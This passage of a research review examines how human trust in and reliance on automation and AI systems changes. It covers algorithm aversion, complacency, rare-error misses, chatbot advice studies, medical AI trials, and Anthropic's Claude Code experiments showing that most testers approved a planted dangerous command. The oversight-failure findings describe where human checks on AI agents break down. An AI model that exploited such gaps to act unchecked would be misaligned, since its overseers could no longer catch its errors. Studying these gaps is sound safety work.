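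The link between trust and use also looks weaker than it did. In Jieun Lee's second replication, the correlation between trust in the pump and time spent in automatic mode was only 0.09. Use varied widely between groups, with Muir and Moray's six students leaving the pump on automatic about 12% of the time and the two Japanese groups 64% and 27%. These groups are too small to show how much people in general would rely on such a pump.

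The second replication also showed that distrust of the pump and poor performance had different causes. Scores fell but trust did not when the pump delivered a steady 10% more than the operator had asked for, whereas trust fell when the display showed randomly wrong readings. People judged the pump by what they could see. An AI system that writes clear summaries but sometimes gets a clause wrong would do well if people judged it the same way.

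### Trust and self-confidence

In 1994, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, a pattern Gao and Lee later modelled. In John Lee's thesis, a model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used three automatic controllers. The biases matched people's general attitudes to automation.

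Two people with the same moderate trust in a system may therefore use it very differently. Suppose the analyst and a new colleague both think the AI system gets 80% of contract summaries right. The analyst believes she would get 95% right, so she writes the important ones herself. Her colleague expects to get 60% right, so he gives the system all of them. If the colleague's estimate is accurate, the person who relies more on the system is also less able to catch its mistakes.

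Jieun Lee's data show the same pattern, but more weakly. Operators used automatic control 31% of the time in the 33 cases where their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and 25% of the time in the 49 cases where their self-confidence was higher. The difference in manual adjustments was larger, with 19 per run in the first group of cases and 45 in the second.

Trust and self-confidence are also less separate than the 1994 rule suggests. They rose and fell together in Jieun Lee's second replication, with a correlation of about 0.6, possibly because both depend on how well the plant is running. Yang and colleagues also argue against treating them as independent, because people's trust in an aid rose more when it was right about something they had got wrong.

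The dairy has a more basic limitation as a model of the analyst's work. Its operators chose between two ways of running the pump and could glance at it at any time, but they did not have to decide whether to spend several minutes checking one finished piece of work.

### Why failures count for more than successes

Yang and colleagues measured how a single success or failure by an automated aid changes people's trust in it. They showed 75 people 150 photographs and later asked them which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen. After a first answer, each person received a recommendation from the aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

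| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation from the automated aid lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it. Earlier experiments had found the same imbalance, but with only one or two failures, so it might have been a reaction to a rare event. In this experiment, the imbalance held even though the aid failed 12 times in 40.

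Even an unbiased learner would show much of this asymmetry, which people often attribute to a bias toward bad news. Suppose the analyst thinks a system is right 80% of the time. She already expects successes, so she learns more from a failure. If she gives every result equal weight and updates as the new user did in the learning traps example, a failure lowers her estimate four times as much as a success raises it. In general the ratio is *m*/(1 − *m*), where *m* is her current estimate. The group with the 80% reliable aid ended with an average trust of 74%, which gives a ratio of 2.8, close to what Yang and colleagues observed.

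That explanation is incomplete. The group with the 70% reliable aid ended with average trust of about 57, for which the formula gives a ratio of only 1.3, yet Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the size of the changes. A trust rating is also not quite an estimate of accuracy. People are therefore probably more sensitive to failure than the formula predicts, at least with poor systems. This may be partly because they expect automation to be nearly perfect. Jieun Lee cites earlier evidence that people who start with this expectation may stop using a system when it proves imperfect.

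The consequences of an error also mattered. Trust fell by 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led people to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored it and were right. Yang and colleagues find this worrying because the aid was equally wrong in both cases. But the difference could help someone trying to keep a stable policy. If the analyst catches a wrong figure before it reaches a client, her trust may fall less than if the client finds it, so checking could protect her from both the error and overreacting to it.

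Experiments differ on how completely trust recovers after a failure. Jieun Lee contrasts Lee and Moray's finding that trust did not return to its previous level with more recent driving studies in which it recovered fully after further reliable driving. The later results suggest that one failure need not permanently lower trust, provided the person keeps using the system.

### Algorithm aversion

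In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do given their application details. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

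This is the best-known experimental evidence for disuse. Lee and See had already cited research in which people were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid.

Later experiments suggest that the aversion is largely a reaction to errors people have seen, rather than a general dislike of machines. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then to revise them after receiving advice. People moved further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Experienced national security forecasters were an exception, and discounting the advice made them less accurate. Most participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so these results do not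 necessarily conflict with the earlier ones. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol (2017) found that people used human and automated advice about equally overall, but that one piece of bad advice reduced their use of the automated adviser more than their use of the human one.

The 2015 experiments also forced people to choose between the model and the human, so nobody could trust the model partially. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants were considerably more willing to use the model, even when they could change a forecast only slightly. Letting people overrule a system occasionally may therefore help them keep using it after it has failed. However, the adjustments did not have to improve the forecasts to have this effect, and people who can correct a system a little may feel more in control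 than they are.

### Complacency

In the forecasting experiments, people saw the model's errors without having to look for them. The opposite danger arises when people see errors only if they are watching for them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice.

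For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level. For others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was detecting substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the variable-reliability group. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

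The experiment compared steady with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automation was consistently poor. People may therefore relax when a system is predictable, even if it isn't good. If so, they could monitor an AI system with a constant error rate less closely than one whose quality visibly varies.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very well, whether or not reliability varied. This suggests that they could recognise a failure but had been attending to other things. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of a larger body of research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey also concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also covered automation bias, which includes following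 an aid's wrong advice and failing to act because the aid gave no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent this bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

Letting people experience an aid's failures during training does seem to help somewhat. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, studied people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system. The researchers could see which readings each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis, so they measured checking directly, not just missed errors. People who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail. This result is better than the review's general conclusion would suggest, but some people still did not check everything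 they should have.

It is harder to tell whether any of this behaviour is a mistake. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove that someone was complacent. A person with three tasks cannot watch one gauge all the time, and will miss some events even if they divide their attention optimally. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should look and show that they looked less often. The 1993 experiment found a difference between two groups but did not establish how much either group should have monitored.

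The analyst's situation resembles the experiment because she reviews the AI system's output while doing other work. But the participants could notice a malfunction by glancing at a display, whereas she has to read the contract to find a wrong clause in a fluent summary. People who neglect checks that take a second may well neglect ones that take several minutes. However, she can review the output later, in an hour set aside only for checking, which is closer to the condition in which people detected failures well.

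### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even attentive checkers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

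It differs from complacency because the searchers had only one task and examined every image. The errors seem to have two causes. People who seldom find a target give up on each image sooner, and they also want stronger evidence before they report one. Wanting stronger evidence is partly sensible, because an ambiguous shape is more likely to be harmless when targets are rare.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" button. When they let people correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. It also appears in experienced professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms to the normal workload at a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare,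 and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

These percentages may not apply to contracts. If something similar happens there, however, the analyst's detection rate depends on how accurate her AI system is. Suppose that 1% of the results are wrong, a check takes 3 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 360 minutes. If she catches 93% of errors, each check saves an average of 3.3 minutes and is worthwhile, but if she catches 70%, it saves only 2.5 minutes, less than the check takes. A firm that tested her on a batch in which half the results were wrong might measure the higher rate and wrongly assume that she would do as well in a normal week. Some airports project fake weapons into X-ray images partly for this reason.

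A more accurate system is still usually safer overall, because the drop in errors outweighs the less effective checking. If the analyst checks 1,000 results, 10% of which are wrong, and catches 84% of the errors, 16 get through. If 1% are wrong and she catches 70%, three get through.

### Who settles in the middle

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust at the end averaged 57, 74 and 82 out of 100 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. In the group with the least reliable aid, the standard deviation was about 26 points, so some people trusted the aid a great deal and others hardly at all, even though the averages look like well-calibrated partial trust. The experiment was also short, with the 40 trials taking people tested in person about nine minutes on average.

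Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, grouped people by how their trust changed over time. Participants watched a recorded drive in a simulated self-driving car through ten intersections. They rated their trust after each intersection and could press a key to signal that they wanted to take over. At some intersections the car braked late and hard. The analysis covered 138 people whose car did this at least once.

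Trust typically rose at first, dropped when the car braked badly and then recovered more slowly than it had grown. Liu and colleagues divided the participants into 102 "confident" people and 36 "skeptical" ones. The skeptical group started with less trust, lost it faster after bad braking and trusted the car less during the recovery, even at intersections where they did not want to take over. Some people's trust stayed low no matter how well the car drove.

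Separate models for the two groups predicted trust about 30% more accurately than a single model for everyone. Dividing people by age, gender or driving style helped much less. Part of the improvement is to be expected, because the researchers had formed the groups from the same trust ratings that the models then predicted. Two groups fitted the data better than three to six did, but they were only moderately separated, so people may be better described as spread along a range from confident to skeptical.

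Neither group is defined by trust that settles at a middle level. A classification from other studies comes closer. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes studies in which people worked with simulated robots that advised them about dangers in buildings. The researchers in those studies sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". Bayesian decision makers adjust their trust to the robot's record in a fairly orderly way, so their trust can settle at a middle level if the robot is moderately reliable. Oscillators' trust swings widely, and disbelievers' trust stays low.

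People whose trust looks stable may also be responding mostly to recent events. Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid alongside automated searchers that reported 20%, 50% or 100% of the targets they found. A model that accounted for the order of events predicted trust better when the searchers' ability changed from trial to trial than when it changed only between long blocks. Dekarske and colleagues suggest people may have given recent performance extra weight. Most of the experiments on how trust changes over time kept a system's overall reliability fixed, so they cannot show whether a person who has settled at a sensible level of trust would notice if the system slowly got worse.

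They also relied heavily on ratings, which can change while behaviour does not. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students videos of a self-driving car. To create a false impression, each session began with ten videos in which the car always succeeded or always failed, depending on the student's group. In the next twenty, it succeeded about 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Each video paused at a critical moment, and the student was asked whether they wanted to take over.

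In both groups, the students' trust ratings quickly came to match the car's performance, but their decisions about taking over did not fully adjust. At all three levels of accuracy, first impressions continued to affect how often those decisions agreed with what the car then did, and students who had first seen failures were less likely to change their minds after seeing the outcome. Because watching videos is safer than driving, the students might have acted differently in a real car. But if the same thing happens with AI systems, the analyst could come to describe her system's reliability quite accurately and still use it according to her impression from the first week.

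## Controlled experiments with language models and AI agents

In 2026 Anthropic tested how well people review the approval prompts of its programming agent, Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a mock environment rather than on their own projects. They knew only that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

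According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, at a rate that did not fall as sessions got longer. The check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check had let through. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default for most subscribers, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison.

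The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the complacency that earlier researchers found in simulated cockpits, but it explains only a small part of the failure. Even if every tester had done as well as the early ones, 83% would still have approved the command, so most testers were apparently not reading closely from the start.

The fall may also be partly an artefact of which testers reached the later prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and testers who approve everything without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read. The rarity of dangerous commands probably contributed too, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

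It is also unclear how many testers failed to notice the danger. Some may have read the command and approved it because nothing in a mock environment was worth protecting. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. The experiment measured whether people accepted an action, which is not quite the same as whether they noticed it was dangerous, and neither measures how far they trusted the agent.

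Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, point out that experiments on AI advice differ in whether they measure people's reported trust or their reliance on the advice. Experiments need a separate measure of whether people detect errors. A user can accept a wrong answer because she didn't check it, checked it but missed the mistake, or saw the mistake and thought it didn't matter. Training her to find errors would help only in the second case.

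Whatever the cause, rejection rates this low make reading prompts a poor use of time. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to read. A user who rejects 17% of dangerous commands spends about 8 hours reading for each one she stops. If she rejects 5%, she spends about 28 hours. The reading could still be worthwhile if the command she stops would have deleted a company's customer records.

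### Following wrong answers

Chatbot users usually have more evidence than a line of code in a prompt, because they can work out an answer themselves and compare it with the chatbot's. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied whether they do this, using seven questions that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

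Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. It was wrong about half the time. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

People with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

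The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were mistakes people tend to make unaided. A participant who had already thought of "10 cents" before reading it in the chatbot's answer still counts as having followed the chatbot. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem. The table shows the share of questions people got right in the first and third experiments. In the third, some participants were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each answer.

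| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. That average includes questions on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected accuracy only when people consulted it, it lowered accuracy in those cases by about 27 points, so many people missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

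They nevertheless did better with the chatbot than without it. Their accuracy averaged about 51% across its right and wrong answers, compared with 46% for people working alone. If they had behaved the same way with a worse chatbot, it would have helped them on average as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. So accepting most of its answers was not foolish for people who found the questions hard. The participants with pay and feedback did much better on their own, which raises the threshold to about 53% for them, so a chatbot that was right half the time did not help them on average.

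People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77%) than those without it (65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Their confidence did not fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers. In the first experiment, nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they could have found out only by solving the questions themselves.

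Stated trust did correlate with acceptance in this study. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer they had asked for. However, they filled in the scale after answering the questions, so their trust may have risen because the chatbot seemed helpful during the session.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that it made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. The pattern of use is more relevant to partial trust. On average, people opened the chat for 52% of the questions on which it was available, but much of this apparent moderation came from mixing people who hardly used the chatbot with people who used it most of the time. Of the 485 people, 170 opened it for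 at most one of six questions, so the other 315 must have opened it for between four and five of the six on average.

### Staying selective

The third experiment is the best evidence in this series that people can use a chatbot and still catch some of its mistakes. Participants in one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%. The group with pay and feedback was therefore better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

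Even so, these participants followed more than half of the wrong answers, and they did worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. Shaw and Nave also gave pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't separate the effects. The analyst's firm could easily reward accuracy, but it can't tell her straight after each contract summary whether she was right to accept it. If feedback caused most of the improvement, a bonus alone would help less than the experiment suggests.

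This experiment is also less relevant to long-term use without feedback, because its participants found out about mistakes from feedback, without having to check. The same is true of the learners in Trattner's model.

### Doctors with wrong advice and with good advice

We might expect professionals to resist bad advice better than people answering puzzles for a few dollars. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the details.

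The system's first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists put about 80% of the mammograms in the correct category when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were also less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but the drop was smaller, from 82% to 46%.

Part of the gap arises because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions compared with no advice. The opening run of successes may also have mattered, but we can't tell how much without a comparison group that started differently. Ten straight successes would have led the new user in the learning traps example to raise her estimate of the system's accuracy from 80% to 93%. The radiologists' system was right only 70% of the time after its opening run.

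The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a later randomized trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, of doctors who had been taught about the danger. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted.

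According to the newsletter AI-Rx, one group of physicians received ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases and scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If the advice did no harm in the other three cases, the physicians lost about 23 points on each case where ChatGPT was wrong. Errors in one case out of 20 would then lower the average by only about 1 point, although doctors might catch a smaller share of errors that rare.

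The trial shows how wrong advice affected trained physicians. It does not show whether they would have been better off without AI, because both groups had ChatGPT, or that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it.

Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a 2024 trial with 50 physicians from family, internal and emergency medicine.

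Access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it gained only about an eighth of what it could have added.

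They may have rejected its better suggestions, or they may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. We can't tell which from the final scores. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept all of a fluent system's advice. Together, the trials suggest that doctors' partial trust is often misplaced, because they accept too much wrong advice and benefit too little from correct advice.

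Most of the trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that few randomized studies have tested AI support during a consultation. A doctor who is listening to a patient has less attention for checking the AI's advice, but can ask the patient a question that exposes a mistake.

### Trust and reliance moving apart

Unlike these experiments, *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) followed people's trust from one exchange with the AI to the next. In the study, 302 people wrote a short argumentative essay with help from GPT-4.1. Before each new request, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could finish the task alone, a belief psychologists call self-efficacy.

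Trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn, and self-efficacy fell by 0.12. Most individuals changed little, however. Park and colleagues counted a change of at least two points as meaningful, and by that standard 76.5% of the writers had stable trust throughout, 15.6% ended with more and only 1% ended with less. Self-efficacy was stable for 56.6%, ended lower for 27.5%, and fell but recovered for another 10.9%.

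Trust increased mainly among writers who started with less of it. Their initial ratings averaged 4.0, compared with about 6.0 for writers whose trust was stable. Someone who starts at 6 can't rise by two points on a scale that ends at 7, so the method could not have detected an increase in many of the most trusting writers.

The two small trends matter more together than separately. In the older experiments on machinery, operators tended to use automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. If writers behave similarly, their reliance on the model depends on the gap between the two ratings, which widened by about 0.23 points per turn, or more than a point over five turns. A writer could come to depend more on the model because she felt less able to manage without it, even if she had learned nothing about its accuracy.

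Writers whose self-efficacy fell asked for direct edits more often than those whose self-efficacy was stable. Those who lost confidence and recovered it asked for feedback on their own writing more often than those who did not recover. The requests may have caused the difference in confidence, but writers who were already struggling may also have been more willing to hand over their drafts. Park and colleagues did not plant errors in the model's replies, so we can't tell from their results whether the more trusting writers would have missed more errors.

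In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tried to change users' trust in a chatbot with an interface that breaks its answers into separate claims and matches each with evidence from the source papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and points out what the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used it for one editing task and an ordinary interface with source citations for another. In each task, they revised a draft of about 300 words that a language model had written about research on Mars missions.

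The new interface lowered average trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a 7-point scale, but reliance hardly changed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft survived editing, where 1 means the person changed nothing. The average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with the new interface. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text, but this link disappeared with the new one.

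The participants' comments suggest why. They were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task, the system was slow, and over half mentioned the lack of time. One said the time limit had made them depend on the AI more and check less. Another did not believe everything the model said but thought it "close enough to complete the task at hand". These people had doubts but did not act on them because doing so would have taken more effort than the task seemed to deserve.

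However, the share of a draft that survives editing is a crude measure of reliance. A person who checks every claim, finds them all correct and leaves the text alone gets the same score as someone who never reads it. One participant made no edits but questioned the system to verify its answers. The measure also gives a change of wording as much weight as a corrected figure. With only 26 participants, whose scores varied widely, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

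Sources have worked better in other experiments. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite work by Sunnie Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. Showing evidence can therefore make people more selective, at least when the evidence takes little effort to use.

### Recovery after errors

Experiments on legal decisions give a more encouraging picture of how reliance develops. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and co-workers asked people to estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases with AI advice. Some people received advice from an accurate model and others from an inaccurate one, and some of the accompanying explanations were more human-like than others.

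In the fuller account, *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (2024), participants gave one estimate before seeing the AI's advice and another afterwards, a design that can measure partial reliance on a single answer. If someone first estimates 24 months, the AI's estimate is 36 and she settles on 30, she has moved halfway. An experiment that only let people accept or reject the AI's answer would have to record her response as one or the other.

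People trusted and relied on the accurate model more. Over the 20 cases, their reliance did not decline, and their stated trust in the accurate model rose. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the model was accurate. A replication gave similar results.

Trust in one case also predicted reliance in later cases, and reliance predicted later trust. A feedback loop like the one Lee and See described needs these links, but they do not necessarily lead people to an extreme. That depends on how strong the links are and how much new evidence comes in.

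Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, examined what happens when a usually accurate system makes a mistake. They had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving its advice, with an error either early or late in the sequence. Stated trust fell after an error at either point but quickly recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

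This looks close to a stable equilibrium, but the experiment disturbed reliance in only one direction. To show that a middle level is stable, researchers would also have to push people's reliance above that level, perhaps with a lucky run of correct answers, and see whether it came back down.

One failure should count for less against a longer record, so the milder response to late errors is not necessarily complacency. In the traps example, an error after ten successes would lower the new user's estimate only from 93% to 88%, and she would keep using the system, whereas she quits when the first result is wrong.

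Early errors do not always have a lasting effect. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) compared early and late errors and found that timing no longer had a significant effect when users had more control over how to use an algorithm's predictions. This fits the earlier finding that people who can adjust a model's forecasts are more willing to use it after seeing it fail. A bad first week might matter less if the analyst can correct a summary instead of having to accept or discard it.

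These recoveries of trust all followed errors that people noticed, since an unnoticed error can't lower trust. In the experiments with Claude Code and with wrong medical advice, many people accepted the errors, so they had no loss of trust to recover from.

### From one session to months of use

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour or less. The writers in *Authorship Drift* averaged fewer than five requests each, and Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven questions. Trends over such short periods can't simply continue at the same rate. If trust rose by 0.11 points per turn from a rating of 6, it would reach the top of the scale after nine turns, but the analyst makes 100 requests a week.

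A decline within one session can also have different causes, with opposite implications for the long run. If the late testers in Anthropic's experiment missed the dangerous command because they were tired or bored, they would start again at 17% after a night's sleep, and shorter sessions would solve much of the problem. If they had learned that prompts are always harmless, they might start the next day at 5%. Testing the same people again a week later would help distinguish these explanations.

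In one experiment from Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks while its performance changed. Across the studies in the thesis, trust and reliance changed differently over time. Some first experiences anchored people's behaviour and led them to rely temporarily too much or too little on the AI. People also grew more tolerant of a system's errors as they became familiar with it. Kahr warns that this recovery of trust may not always be appropriate.

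Two weeks is still too short to observe some of the most important changes. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) argues that single-session studies can't show whether the effects of prompts to think critically will last. People who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, as they do with security warnings. An intervention that doubles the number of errors people catch in one session might therefore have no effect months later.

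De Jong also distinguishes appropriate reliance from the ability to judge without help. A doctor who reviews AI diagnoses every day may perform well in each session while slowly losing the skill that makes the reviews useful. Measures of trust and acceptance could remain steady as this happens. Researchers would have to test the doctor without the AI repeatedly over months to detect the loss, or plant errors in the AI's advice and record how many the doctor still finds.

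## Usage logs and field studies over weeks and months

Companies that run AI systems can observe users for much longer than most experimenters can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

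Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

### Drift, or a different way of checking

The rise in auto-approval is gradual, so it could be drift toward full reliance by users who never decided how much supervision the agent needs. Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users still supervise the agent but do it differently. New users approve each action in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

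The extra interruptions support this reading only weakly, because a user who sees approval prompts can also stop an action by rejecting it. If each turn contains three prompts and the user rejects 3% of them, about 9% of turns will include a rejection, which is the same as the rate at which experienced users interrupt. Someone who switches from approving each action to watching the agent work could therefore interrupt more often without stopping it any more often than before.

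Many interruptions also have little to do with checking. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had the help they needed (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7%). An impatient user who never reads the agent's code would still add to the interruption rate.

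Separate interruption rates for sessions with and without auto-approval would help explain the rise. If the whole rise came from people switching to auto-approval, and both kinds of session had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns when they approve each action and about 21% when they don't. A measured rate near 21% in auto-approved sessions would mean that people who let the agent run are watching it closely. If the rate is much lower, something else, such as harder tasks, must have raised the overall rate.

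The best evidence would be the share of the agent's mistakes that users catch. Researchers could collect sessions in which the agent did something harmful, measure how often and how soon the user stepped in, and check whether the same people get worse at this over time. They could also check whether users go back to approving each action when they move from a hobby project to a customer database, or when an update makes the agent worse.

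In software that other companies built on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. People seem to supervise individual steps least on the tasks with the most chances to go wrong. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks.

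Stepping in late is often good enough, because people can undo most of what agents do. Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. Programmers can also test code before they release it. Anthropic expects people to move away from step-by-step approval more slowly, or in a different way, where verifying a result takes as much expertise as producing it. This applies more to the analyst's contract summaries than to her scripts.

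Some of the supervision comes from the agent's questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions keep users involved even if they forget to check. But the agent asks only when it detects some uncertainty, so it doesn't ask about mistakes it is confident in.

### Who is in the logs, and what changed around them

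The experienced users in Anthropic's comparison were unusually frequent users. The figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day, including weekends. People that enthusiastic may have given the agent more freedom from the start than typical newcomers did.

The auto-approval rate could double without any user changing their habits. In a group of 100 new users, 20 might always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 find the prompts tedious and leave, 20 of the remaining 50 auto-approve, which is 40%. Real departures are probably less lopsided, but they could explain part of the rise. Anthropic can link a user's requests across Claude Code sessions, so it could check for this by following the same accounts over time.

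A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Even with this many sessions, the average is fewer than two per person, which is enough to describe what people use the agent for but not how one person's checking changes.

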